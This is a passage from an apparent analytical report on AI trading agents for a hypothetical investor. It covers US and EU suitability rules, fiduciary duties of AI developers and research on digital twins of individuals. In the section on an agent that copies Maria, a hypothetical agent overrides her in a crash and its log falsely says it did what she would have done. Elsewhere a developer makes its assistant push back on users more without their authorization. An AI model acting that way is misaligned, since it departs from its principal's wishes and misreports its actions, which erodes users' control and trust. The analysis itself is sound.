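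FINRA's older standard, *2111. Suitability*, requires recommendations to fit the customer's aims, circumstances and ability to bear loss. It no longer applies where Reg BI does, but it still covers, for example, recommendations to companies. The rule also bears on Maria's habits, because the broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades isn't excessive, even if each trade is suitable taken alone. Reg BI's care obligation covers a series of recommended trades in the same way.

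In the European Union, the MiFID II directive requires firms to assess suitability whenever they give investment advice or manage a client's portfolio. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which took effect that October, explain how. The European Commission proposed changes to the retail investment rules in 2023, so anyone building for European clients should check the current text of the directive before relying on the details.

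### A suitability assessment for Maria

An adviser assessing Maria needs to know her objectives, what she understands about investing, how much risk she is willing to take and how much she can afford to lose. Suppose she has no other savings and no pension beyond state benefits, and she needs $500,000 at 65 to keep her home and her way of life.

| What the adviser checks | What Maria reports | What the adviser finds |
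| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | "Growth" | She needs $500,000 in 20 years, which takes a return of about 4.7% a year |
| Knowledge and experience | "Experienced" | She trades often, but can't explain why three chip makers are riskier than a broad fund |
| Willingness to take risk | "High" | She would accept a 10% loss in a year, and has sold after falls |
| Capacity to bear loss | "I'll manage" | A permanent loss of 6% would use up her margin |

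The objectives come first because the rest depends on them. The adviser can't learn from "growth" alone how much money Maria needs or when, and without those figures can't judge what loss would hurt her.

How much Maria needs to know depends on the service. If the adviser only recommends investments and Maria decides, ESMA expects her to understand each one. If the adviser manages the portfolio for her, she can know less about the individual investments, but should still understand the portfolio's overall risk and the general risks of each type of investment it holds.

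To judge how much risk Maria is willing to take, the adviser asks her about specific losses, because she may be happy with "high risk" in the abstract but unhappy about losing $40,000. Her sales in past crashes are also evidence, though she may have sold for another reason, such as needing cash.

Maria's capacity for loss can mostly be calculated. At 5% growth, she would have $531,000 at 65, which is $31,000 more than she needs. A permanent loss of about $11,500 today would use up that margin, and a permanent loss of a fifth of her savings would leave her about $75,000 short.

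Many advisers would say that a 45-year-old has a fairly high capacity for loss, because the market would have 20 years to recover from a fall. But Maria tends to sell when the market falls, and she would benefit from a recovery only if she stayed invested. An adviser could still reasonably put her capacity somewhat higher than the table does, particularly if she agreed in advance to a plan that made panic selling difficult.

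The SEC's example of reasonable advice is to recommend investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks". The lower of the two, ability or willingness, therefore limits the risk in the portfolio. Maria may be sincere in rating her risk tolerance as high at 45, but that won't reduce her bills at 70. And if a rich client is unwilling to tolerate losses, the adviser can't put her into shares just because she could afford a crash.

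ESMA, too, requires firms to make sure the client can bear any possible losses. It also warns them not to imply that the client decides what is suitable, for instance by asking her to confirm that an investment suits her. The firm remains responsible for that judgment even if it issues a disclaimer.

A safer portfolio may not get Maria to $500,000. At 3% a year she would have about $361,000. To make up the difference at that rate, she would have to save about $5,200 more each year. She could also retire later, live on less, or knowingly take more risk than her margin allows in the hope of avoiding the other three options. The assessment shows the conflict, but the rules give no formula for resolving it. The adviser has to explain the options to her and then recommend something she can afford.

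### Clients who misjudge themselves

ESMA tells firms not to rely too heavily on clients' self-assessment and suggests other ways to question them. A firm can show Maria good and bad scenarios and see how she responds, instead of asking whether she understands risk. It can test her knowledge of a product with multiple-choice questions that have right answers, and ask about her income and debts to find out whether she has enough money to invest. Firms should also avoid questions that cover several things at once, and think about the order of the questions and the layout of the form.

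The firm then has to check the answers against each other. ESMA lists little knowledge combined with an aggressive attitude to risk as an example of a contradiction, and this describes Maria well. The firm should contact her to resolve the contradiction, because classifying her as a "medium" investor by averaging her questionnaire and her trading record would hide it.

ESMA expects clients to overestimate their knowledge and experience, and thinks this may be more likely when they deal with software and have little or no contact with a person. It therefore says firms that offer robo-advice should build in checks for inconsistent answers, and tell clients how far humans are involved, what information the advice is based on and how it will be updated. Firms should also document and test their algorithms, keep records of changes, and be ready to suspend the advice if they find an error that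 could make it unsuitable.

ESMA treats overconfidence and loss aversion differently. It considers a client's inflated view of their own knowledge an error that the firm has to guard against. But it suggests asking how a client would react to a falling portfolio in order to learn how much risk the client tolerates. If Maria says that she would sell, the firm should take this into account. The guidelines don't require the firm to talk her out of it first, so they leave open whether her dislike of losses is a mistake.

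Two of ESMA's warnings apply to agents that learn from their users. A firm may fill in parts of the questionnaire from a client's past trades if the data are objective and reliable and the client can correct the result, but it should not predict her experience from assumptions. So an agent could use a copy of Maria to find questions worth asking, but should be wary of using the copy's predictions as her answers. ESMA also worries that firms will induce clients to change their profiles so that an unsuitable product appears to fit, and suggests checking for profiles that change too often or just before a purchase. An agent that chats with Maria every day could talk her into a riskier profile without either of them noticing it happen.

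American rules allow somewhat more trust in clients. The SEC thinks an adviser that has made a reasonable inquiry can generally rely on what clients report about their finances, and shouldn't be at fault if a client misled it. But the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* of April 2023, which gives the staff's views and has no legal force, lists inconsistencies in a client's profile among the reasons to gather more information. Under the bulletin, an adviser that can't get enough information should generally decline to recommend anything.

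### When the client insists

Suppose Maria wants to move $20,000 from her index fund into the three chip makers, even though her adviser has told her not to. What happens next depends mostly on the service she is using.

An American broker can usually place the order. Reg BI's best-interest standard applies only when the broker makes a recommendation, so it doesn't cover an unsolicited order, meaning one that was the customer's own idea. Marking an order "unsolicited" doesn't exempt a broker who in fact recommended the shares. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, regulators ask whether a reasonable person would take it as a call to action and how closely the sender tailored it to the customer. A general article about chip makers probably isn't a recommendation, but a message telling Maria "you have $20,000 in your index fund that would do better in these three shares" almost certainly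 is.

An investment adviser's duty covers the whole relationship, so it still applies when the client has an idea of her own. The SEC's interpretation sets no procedure for a client who insists on her idea. A careful adviser would explain the objection and keep a record of it. Maria and her adviser could also agree that she will keep $20,000 in a separate account that the adviser doesn't manage, provided she understands what she is giving up.

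In Europe, a firm may not recommend an investment that fails the suitability test, even if the client insists on it. She can still buy it without advice. For such purchases, MiFID II normally requires an "appropriateness" test, which covers only the client's knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate for her, the firm must warn her but may then go ahead. For simpler products, such as ordinary listed shares, the firm can offer an execution-only service, which skips the test if the client takes the initiative and the firm tells her it is not doing the test. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* cover both services.

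Maria could therefore buy the chip makers' shares in an execution-only account without anyone asking whether she can afford to lose the money. The law protects her much more from bad advice by her adviser than from her own bad ideas. Feinberg would approve, at least if Maria understands the risk, but the broker doesn't have to check that she does.

An AI agent makes these categories harder to apply. Suppose Maria's only instruction is "trade as I would", and the agent buys the chip makers while she is asleep. She asked for the strategy without seeing this trade. If a European firm provided the agent and ran her account at its own discretion, this would look like portfolio management, and the firm would have to assess suitability. Her instruction to copy her would be part of the mandate, but it couldn't justify losses she can't afford. If Maria instead runs the software herself through an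 ordinary brokerage account, the broker may see only a series of orders from its customer.

### Who owes the duty when the agent is software

With a registered robo-adviser, the firm owes the duty and uses the software to do the work. Robinhood's arrangement is less clear, because the broker maintains that hosting its customers' agents is not advice. If Robinhood is right, it has no duty under Reg BI to check whether the trades suit the customer. Whether the company that makes the model counts as an investment adviser is unsettled.

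Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's view on brokerage AI agents. They see serious questions about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. An SEC proposal on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive analytics might have answered some of these questions, but the agency withdrew it and 13 others in June 2025. To try again, the SEC would have to restart the rulemaking process (Mikkelson and Occhipinto (2025), in *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers*). FINRA has taken a firmer line with the firms it oversees and wants them to tighten their AI controls going into 2027 (Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit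 under scrutiny*).

General agency law doesn't fill the gap. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. On that view, Maria's trading software owes her no duties, and she is responsible for the orders it places. This made good sense in 2006, when a program mostly did what its user told it. It fits less well when the program chooses the trades and its user couldn't have predicted them.

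Some legal scholars use agency law as a guide to the problems AI agents raise, even if it doesn't strictly apply to them. Noam Kolt, for instance, looks for the problems that principals have always had with human agents, who know things the principal doesn't, have discretion and may have divided loyalties. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and well-chosen incentives, will work as well on systems that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

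Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of MIT consider whether language models can carry out "their fiduciary duties" as the models take on more of an adviser's work. Their paper, *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*, is summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026). They compare the models with older robo-advisers on care and loyalty, and propose research on building fiduciary standards into AI systems, including compliance modules and rules that regulators help to design.

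Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the fiduciary duty on the developer, meaning whoever controls how the assistant behaves. His argument is mainly moral, though he draws on legal doctrine. Not everyone with power over another person is a fiduciary; employers, for example, are not. Lange thinks a developer becomes one by undertaking to act for the user, which it does by designing an assistant that presents itself as on the user's side and invites reliance over months. The duty can also arise with a general-purpose assistant if someone uses it for long enough and entrusts it with personal information.

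The developer then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candor. If it trains the assistant to keep people engaged, it has a conflict of interest even if no one is harmed, just as a trustee breaches her duty by investing the trust's money in a venture she profits from, even if the venture succeeds. The developer must eliminate the conflict or keep it from influencing the assistant, and must stop the activity if it can do neither. The same would apply to a trading agent whose maker earned a fee on every trade.

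Good faith matters most for an agent that improves on its user's judgment. Lange imagines a developer that updates its assistant to push back on requests more often, because the developer believes this is better for users. It expects to lose business, and it announces the change and its reasons. Lange still considers the update a breach of good faith, even if the developer is right, because users never authorized it to act on its own view of what is good for them. He makes an exception for changes the law requires, and suggests letting users choose their own settings where possible.

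If an update made Maria's agent refuse to sell in a crash, she could therefore object even if holding made her richer. But Lange gives developers wide latitude over the initial design, so a new customer who signed up for the same agent could not object. A customer's right to object would then depend heavily on what they accepted at sign-up, when they know least about how the agent will behave in a crash. It would be better if developers described the feature plainly and let both customers switch it off.

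These writers disagree less than they seem to. A model can carry out a duty as an employee does, but nobody can fine it or make it pay Maria back, so a person or company must still be responsible for Lo and Ross's compliance modules. Lange argues that the duties fall on whoever has control, and that parties who share control also share the duties. For Maria's agent, the model's maker would be responsible for training that favored its own interests, and the broker for any safeguards it controls. He leaves open who would be responsible for a model she ran on her own computer.

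The legal scholar Jack Balkin made the broader proposal that online companies should be fiduciaries for their users, which Lina Khan and David Pozen have strongly criticized. In Lange's summary, they object that the companies have structural conflicts of interest, that enforcement is difficult at scale, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger regulation. Lange answers by limiting his own proposal to long-term assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. That helps with the last objection, but a company that earns money from its users' trades would have much the same conflict under either proposal.

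### Where the law favors copying, and where it favors improving

The law comes closest to having an agent copy the client's judgment when that judgment is about her aims, such as Maria's refusal to own tobacco shares. ESMA wants firms to ask about sustainability preferences neutrally, and suggests also asking whether the client wants to exclude any activities. The firm first finds products that suit her finances, knowledge and other objectives, then picks the ones that also meet her preferences. If none do, she may change her preferences for that one recommendation, but she can't change her capacity for loss to make a product suitable.

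The law favors improving on Maria's judgment about facts, costs and risk. If a European adviser recommended moving $20,000 from the index fund to the chip makers, it would have to show that the expected benefits of the switch exceeded its costs, and correctly predicting that she would have made the trade wouldn't count as a benefit. American advisers likewise need a reasonable basis for believing that their advice is in her best interest. This is judged objectively at the time they give the advice, so it wouldn't matter if the shares later doubled.

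An agent that improves on Maria's judgment still shouldn't change her plan without asking her. According to ESMA, a portfolio manager who wants to make a change that the client's mandate doesn't permit, such as moving from shares to bonds, has to discuss it with the client and agree on a new mandate. An agent that thinks Maria's plan is wrong should likewise tell her, and meanwhile keep following it if it is lawful and still suits her.

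Much of the rest is up to the adviser. The rules don't settle how much weight to give a panic sale six years ago against a calm answer today, or whether Maria should save more or retire later. They also don't require the cheapest product if another serves her better. Two competent advisers could lawfully give her different portfolios. A company building an agent for her has to make these choices in advance and should record its reasons, because ESMA expects firms to be able to reconstruct afterwards why they made or recommended each investment.

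## Building a copy of someone's judgment and testing it

Maria's agent needs an estimate of what she would do, whether it is meant to copy her judgment or improve on it. A digital twin will produce an estimate for any question, even when it predicts her answer no better than a stranger would, so most of the work is finding out which estimates to trust.

### How researchers make a digital twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant first talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer used a script by other researchers, so the team couldn't choose questions that would help on the later tests. The script began with the person's life story and went on to family, work, politics and experiences such as arrest. After each reply, a language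 model decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about favorite trails, but if someone answered a question about work with "I am a dentist", it would move on. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

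The twin is little more than a long prompt. It contains an instruction to simulate a specific real respondent, that person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and up to four questions with their answer options. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; the first used OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions. For the 150 questions that remained, the transcripts still stated the answer to about one in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

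Fine-tuning, the main alternative, changes the model itself and not just the prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews and survey answers, then tested it on other participants. To predict someone's answer to a question this way, the builder needs many other people's answers to the same question. A broker may have those for its risk questionnaire, but not for a choice that none of its clients has faced.

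### How close the copies come

Park and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the twin picked the same answer as the person. As with medical surrogates, the twin needs to beat a fixed rule, which here is always giving the sample's most common answer. That rule was right 59.3% of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time (their test-retest agreement).

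The team had planned to divide each score by test-retest agreement, so that 100% would mean the twin matches people's answers as well as people match their own when asked again. The current version puts the plain percentages first. The table shows both, along with a third measure that places each method on a scale from 0% (always giving the most common answer) to 100% (test-retest agreement).

| Method | Correct | Divided by test-retest agreement | Distance covered from commonest answer to retest |
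| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below 0% |
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Every method scores high in the second column, but even a rule that gives everybody the same answer is 75% as accurate as the person. A score of 92% is therefore further from a finished copy than it sounds. The last column is more useful to a builder because it leaves out what anyone could have guessed. By that measure, the best prompted twin captures about two-thirds of what there seems to be to learn, and the twin built from demographics captures almost none of it.

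A very good copy could agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself, so test-retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a copy's accuracy. Suppose Maria would answer "agree" to some question on nine days out of ten. Two of her answers, given on different days, match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a copy that always answers "agree" matches her 90% of the time. That copy would reproduce her settled view and leave out the days she departs from it, which is already a small step from copying her judgment toward improving on it.

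### Which information is worth collecting

Predictions based on age, gender, race and politics were about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. A short self-description by each participant did no better, at 59.7%. The interview and the surveys each added about ten points, and using both added about three more because they contain partly different information. The interviews helped more with questions about background, work and religion, and the surveys helped more with attitudes. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning also came from personal information beyond demographics, since the model fine-tuned on demographics alone reached only 62.2%.

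A two-hour interview may be longer than a builder needs. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the model seems to use the facts people mention much more than how they talk.

Follow-up questions may not matter much for prediction. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, randomly assigned 293 American homeowners to an AI interviewer that asked follow-ups or to a fixed list of spoken questions about windows and doors. People said more to the AI interviewer, 952 words on average against 609, and covered more themes. The researchers then had a digital twin of each person predict that person's reactions to real advertisements. Twins with interview data generally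 did slightly better than twins with only demographics, but the AI interviewer's transcripts were no more useful than the answers to the fixed list. Showing the twin how the person had responded to one similar advertisement improved its predicted ratings.

Companies often hold old answers they collected for other reasons. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for four decades. Adding more answers made the twins better, but the gains shrank once the most informative three-quarters were included. With the full set, all three models tested were more accurate when the prompt listed the person's raw answers than when it contained a written portrait based on them.

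Social media posts look like a weaker source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a Facebook user's posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as that user. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than with no text at all. They were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and a current model might learn more from the same posts. Still, the result is a reason for caution about building a patient preference predictor from emails and posts, or a double of a chief executive from his podcasts.

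Maria's agent has years of her trades to learn from, but past behavior is the source with the least evidence behind it. Park and colleagues only propose adding observed behavior as a next step, and point to earlier work that used a log of people's computer use to predict what they would do. The advertising result is encouraging, though, because when Maria sold in the last crash, she was responding to an event very like the next one. A sensible first version of her twin would combine her trades, an interview of about half an hour, and her raw questionnaire answers.

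### Choices with money at stake

The scores so far cover only what people say about themselves and the world. The five games in Park and colleagues' study are closer to what an agent would do with Maria's account, because participants could earn up to $10 depending on their choices. In one, a player divides $5 between herself and a stranger. The others test whether people trust a partner, repay trust, contribute to a common pot and cooperate when cheating would earn them more.

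Here the richer information didn't help. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the twin's choice was from the person's. Twins built from demographics missed by 0.27 on average, and twins built from two hours of interview plus surveys missed by 0.29, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the $5 division, a miss of 0.29 would be about $1.45. Predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28. The participants' own choices moved by 0.21 between the two sessions, so there wasn't much room to improve.

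The twins also behaved more like textbook rational actors than the people they copied, an error researchers call hyper-rationality. In these games, they chose the option that earned the most money more often than their humans did. Interviews and surveys together roughly halved seven other distortions, such as twins resembling one another too much, but left hyper-rationality unchanged. Fine-tuning didn't fix it either. It turned the twins from too selfish to too generous, and the fine-tuned models made the same choice for nearly everyone.

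Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out people's values without showing how those values turn into behavior once money or reputation is involved. That fits Maria, who sincerely calls her risk tolerance high and sells when prices fall. Games about sharing and trust are only indirect evidence about trading, however, and the sums were small. (Three of the study's authors later cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They would have preferred a better result on the games, which makes this finding easier to believe.)

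### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Columbia University, reported much less favorable results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other subjects. They invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects ranging from privacy to hiring algorithms, and had each person's digital twin answer the same questions. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data, and measured 164 outcomes in total.

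They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also computed a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

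| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the model default) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers gave no clear gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts, since the difference between 0.748 and 0.746 could easily be chance. The answers clearly helped when measured by correlation, although a correlation of 0.197 is low.

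The two measures can disagree because they reward different things. Suppose Maria would put 40% of a windfall into shares and her brother would put in 60%. One pair of twins answers 50% for both. Another pair answers 50% for Maria and 70% for her brother. Every answer misses by ten points, so both pairs have an accuracy of 0.90. But only the second pair shows that the brother takes more risk. If the builder discovers that the second pair's answers are always ten points too high, subtracting ten corrects them. No adjustment to the first pair's answers can recover the difference between Maria and her brother, because those answers are identical.

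For an agent with one principal, correlation is therefore the better sign that a method has learned something about individuals, while accuracy shows whether its answers are usable as they stand. A builder who looks only at accuracy may overrate a twin that has just learned to answer near the middle of the scale.

The correlation of 0.197 is poor for a copy, partly because these outcomes are hard to predict from the information available. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model separately on each outcome, giving it the same personal data plus up to 650 other people's answers to the same question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the copies used the data less poorly than 0.197 alone suggests.

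### Why the two studies look so different

Some of the difference comes from the scoring. Park and colleagues mostly compute a correlation within one person, across questions, while Peng and colleagues compute it within one question, across people. A high correlation is much easier to get within a person. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that children need love than that taxes are too low, so a model that predicts this pattern for everyone can score well on each person without any information about them. Zhang and Ma (2026) measured both kinds of correlation on the same twins in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. The correlations within a person were medium to large, and most of those within a question were below 0.30.

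How closely the twin's information relates to what it has to predict probably matters more. A twin given someone's answers to most of the General Social Survey, or two hours of material about their life and politics, has information closely related to the remaining survey answers. The Columbia participants faced new studies, often with material nobody had seen before. Kinzinger and Hartmann's result supports this explanation. They also tested whether twins ranked people correctly on each question, but their held-back questions came from the same panel as the twins' information, and their best correlation was 0.59.

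The models differ as well. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, although using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro gave no better results overall. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, twins in the first version of Park's study reached 86% of test-retest agreement when built from interviews and surveys, and 74% when built from demographics. The older model in that version already gained a lot from personal information, so the switch to Claude Opus 5.5 can explain only part of the contrast with Columbia.

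Both studies find that demographics add little and that the copies are hyper-rational. The Columbia twins knew more facts and made more sensible choices than the people they represented. The results suggest that Maria's twin could be quite good at predicting her opinions about debt, retirement and the tobacco industry if she has talked about related subjects. They give much less reason to trust its predictions of how she would act in a situation she has never described.

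### Twins and biases

An agent that copies Maria and one that improves on her judgment would treat habits such as loss aversion differently, so it matters whether twins reproduce them. Zhang and Ma tested this with the classic bias experiments in Twin-2K-500, using six language models. Depending on the model, the twins as a group showed between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that the human participants showed.

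The twins often failed to reproduce common human biases. One experiment tests anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates toward it, by asking participants to estimate how many countries there are in Africa. The twins often just gave the correct answer, 54, and one model did so 99.95% of the time. Many people carry on with a bad plan because they have already paid for it, but five of the six models showed the opposite tendency. In a scenario about a vaccine with risks of its own, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did in the five models whose rates Zhang and Ma give.

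Twins may reproduce a bias as a group without matching the individuals they copy. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reexamined 12 of the experiments using the twins released with the dataset, which use the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each experiment gives two groups different versions of a question. In the framing experiment, which presents the same choice as a gain or as a loss, the change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and only two exceeded 0.10.

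One answer to one trick question is a noisy measure of anybody's habits, so even an excellent twin might not score very high on this test. The model was also weak by the standards of late 2026. Wang and colleagues compared six models in a second test, on how Americans think the opposing party sees them. The average correlation was 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for the much newer GPT-5.4. Fuller descriptions of the respondents moved some models closer to the human results and others further away. Better models and more data help, but on this evidence not nearly enough for a builder to know whether Maria in particular is loss-averse.

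Twins can also pass a bias test for the wrong reason. People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected for them. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly showed this default effect in a famous published experiment, but not in a new one designed to produce it. The model's training data probably described the famous experiment, and the model gave the answers that participants in such studies are known to give. The coin flip that Maria turns down is close to a standard textbook example of loss aversion, so a twin that declines it for her may be reproducing the textbook answer rather than her judgment.

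It is less certain why twins reason this way. Zhang and Ma suggest that training models to give helpful, correct answers may suppress quick, intuitive ones. They add that a model has no body, no money at stake and no shortage of time. Deng and colleagues saw a similar difference in how people explained their reactions to advertisements. The people tended to go by first impressions, while their twins deliberated.

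### What this means for an agent that copies Maria

Suppose Maria's agent does whatever her twin, a model of her judgment, predicts she would do. The market drops by a fifth, and Maria would sell. But the twin was trained on a great deal of sound advice about staying invested, so it predicts that she would hold, and the agent keeps her investments.

If prices recover, Maria ends up richer than if she had sold, and has no complaint. But nobody decided that the agent should overrule her in a crash, and the agent recorded in its log that it did what she would have done. If prices keep falling, she is worse off than if it had copied her, and neither she nor the company will easily find out why. An agent meant to copy someone's judgment can therefore depart from it without telling them, on the decisions where the difference matters most.

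Such a departure doesn't reliably improve on her judgment, either. The twin's errors make it act more like a textbook investor, who may not want what Maria would want on reflection. Even after considering the cost, she might sell so she can sleep. And in Park and colleagues' games, fine-tuning replaced the selfish error with a generous one, so a builder can't count on the error always being in the same direction.

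An agent meant to improve on Maria's judgment has the same problem, because it can't tell her "you would have sold, and I advise against it" unless it knows that she would have sold. For decisions like this one, a count of how often she sold in earlier falls is probably better evidence than her twin's prediction.

### A test for Maria's twin

A builder can find most of these faults with a test that takes Maria perhaps two hours, spread over a few weeks.

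1. Hold back about 100 questions when building the twin, and have both Maria and the twin answer them. Include some that are close to what the twin has seen and some that are far from it, and score the two groups separately. Check that none of the held-back answers appears elsewhere in the prompt.
2. Ask Maria the same questions again two weeks later. Her agreement with herself shows roughly how much there is to predict.
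3. Run the same model on the same questions with no information about her, and then with only her demographics. The twin deserves credit only for what it adds to these scores.
4. Write new bias tasks about her own circumstances, and avoid anything that resembles a famous experiment. For example, describe the same fall in her savings once as money lost and once as money remaining, a few weeks apart, and see whether her answer changes and whether the twin's changes with it.
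5. Hide her most recent trades and have the twin predict them. Zhang and Ma recommend testing models on periods after their training data ends, and this matters a lot for trading, because a model that knows how the 2020 crash ended can't easily answer as someone who didn't. Score the days on which she traded or the market fell sharply. On most other days she did nothing, and a twin that always predicts "nothing" would look superb.

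Suppose Maria agrees with herself on 80 of the 100 questions, the demographics-only version gets 60 right, and the full twin gets 70. The twin has closed half the gap between the demographics-only version and Maria's agreement with herself. But with only 100 questions, its true accuracy could easily be nine points higher or lower, and her record may contain no more than three or four crashes, so her results alone are too few to judge a method. A company with thousands of clients can test the method on all of them, then use Maria's answers mainly to check that she isn't one of the people for whom it fails.

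## Telling a mistake from a preference

Maria's agent should correct her mistakes and leave her preferences alone. A perfect copy of Maria could predict that she will sell when the market falls by a fifth, but the agent also has to know whether selling would be a mistake. Her trading record can't show that, however long it is.

### Why her behavior fits more than one explanation

Maria may sell after the market falls because she wrongly expects it to keep falling, or because she wants to sleep at night and accepts the cost. Both explanations predict that she will sell in every crash, so watching her in another one won't show which is right.

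Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is general. They split any explanation of a person's behavior into a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. They suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any digital twin can offer. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one some planner produces exactly that behavior.

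Some of the explanations that fit Maria's behavior are absurd. She might value nothing and act as she does for no reason. She might value each of her actions for its own sake, including her panic sales, so that she never makes a mistake. She might dislike everything she does and pick the worst option every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Maria's behavior. The absurd ones contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible one also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, which probably makes it longer, though they argue for this step rather than prove it. Reversing an explanation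 also adds almost no length. "Maria wants to be poor, but plans as if she wanted the opposite" is about as simple as "Maria wants to be rich".

Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring people's aims from their behavior, usually avoids the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random slips. If Maria's selling is a mistake, she makes it every time, so it isn't a random slip, and software that relies on this assumption would wrongly infer that she likes to sell low.

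Yet people judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible. An agent needs some of these too, and the two researchers hope that a few will be enough for it to learn the rest from data.

Some of these assumptions are hard to dispute. In certain energy markets, for example, rival suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) are skeptical of most attempts to label people's choices as mistakes, but they accept this one because it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing.

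### Three tests for a habit

A builder can check Maria's habits against something other than her trades in three ways, each with an assumption of its own.

In a belief test, the agent looks for a false belief behind the habit and asks whether Maria would drop the habit if she no longer held that belief. This assumes that if people choose something only because of a factual error, they don't really want it. The agent needs both steps because someone like the man who buys the large pack of coffee can be wrong about the price and still want the large pack.

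In a wording test, the agent describes the same options differently and sees whether her choice changes. This assumes the description doesn't matter to her.

In a second-look test, the agent shows Maria two of her choices that conflict and lets her change either, both or neither. The test assumes that her second thoughts are better than her first.

| Habit | Belief test | Wording test | Second-look test |
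| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking shares | Have her picks beaten a broad fund after costs? If not, would she stop? | Show her own record as a stranger's. Would she give that person $20,000 to invest? | Point out that she would turn the stranger down but goes on trading |
| Selling after a fall | How likely does she think it is that prices will be lower in a year? | Compare "you have lost $40,000" with "you have $160,000 to invest today" | Put her calm plan to hold next to her last sale |
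| Refusing small bets | How bad does she expect to feel after losing $100, and how bad does she feel when it happens? | Offer one bet, then several as a package | Put her two answers next to each other |

Share picking is the easiest habit to judge, because Maria trades to make money and her returns show whether she succeeds. If her picks have done worse than the fund over many years, and she says she would stop trading if she believed they had, her trading is a mistake by her own standard.

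Selling after prices fall could be a mistake or a preference. If Maria puts the chance of lower prices in a year at 80%, the agent can compare her forecast with what happened after earlier falls. If she puts it at 30% and sells anyway, a wrong forecast doesn't explain the sale.

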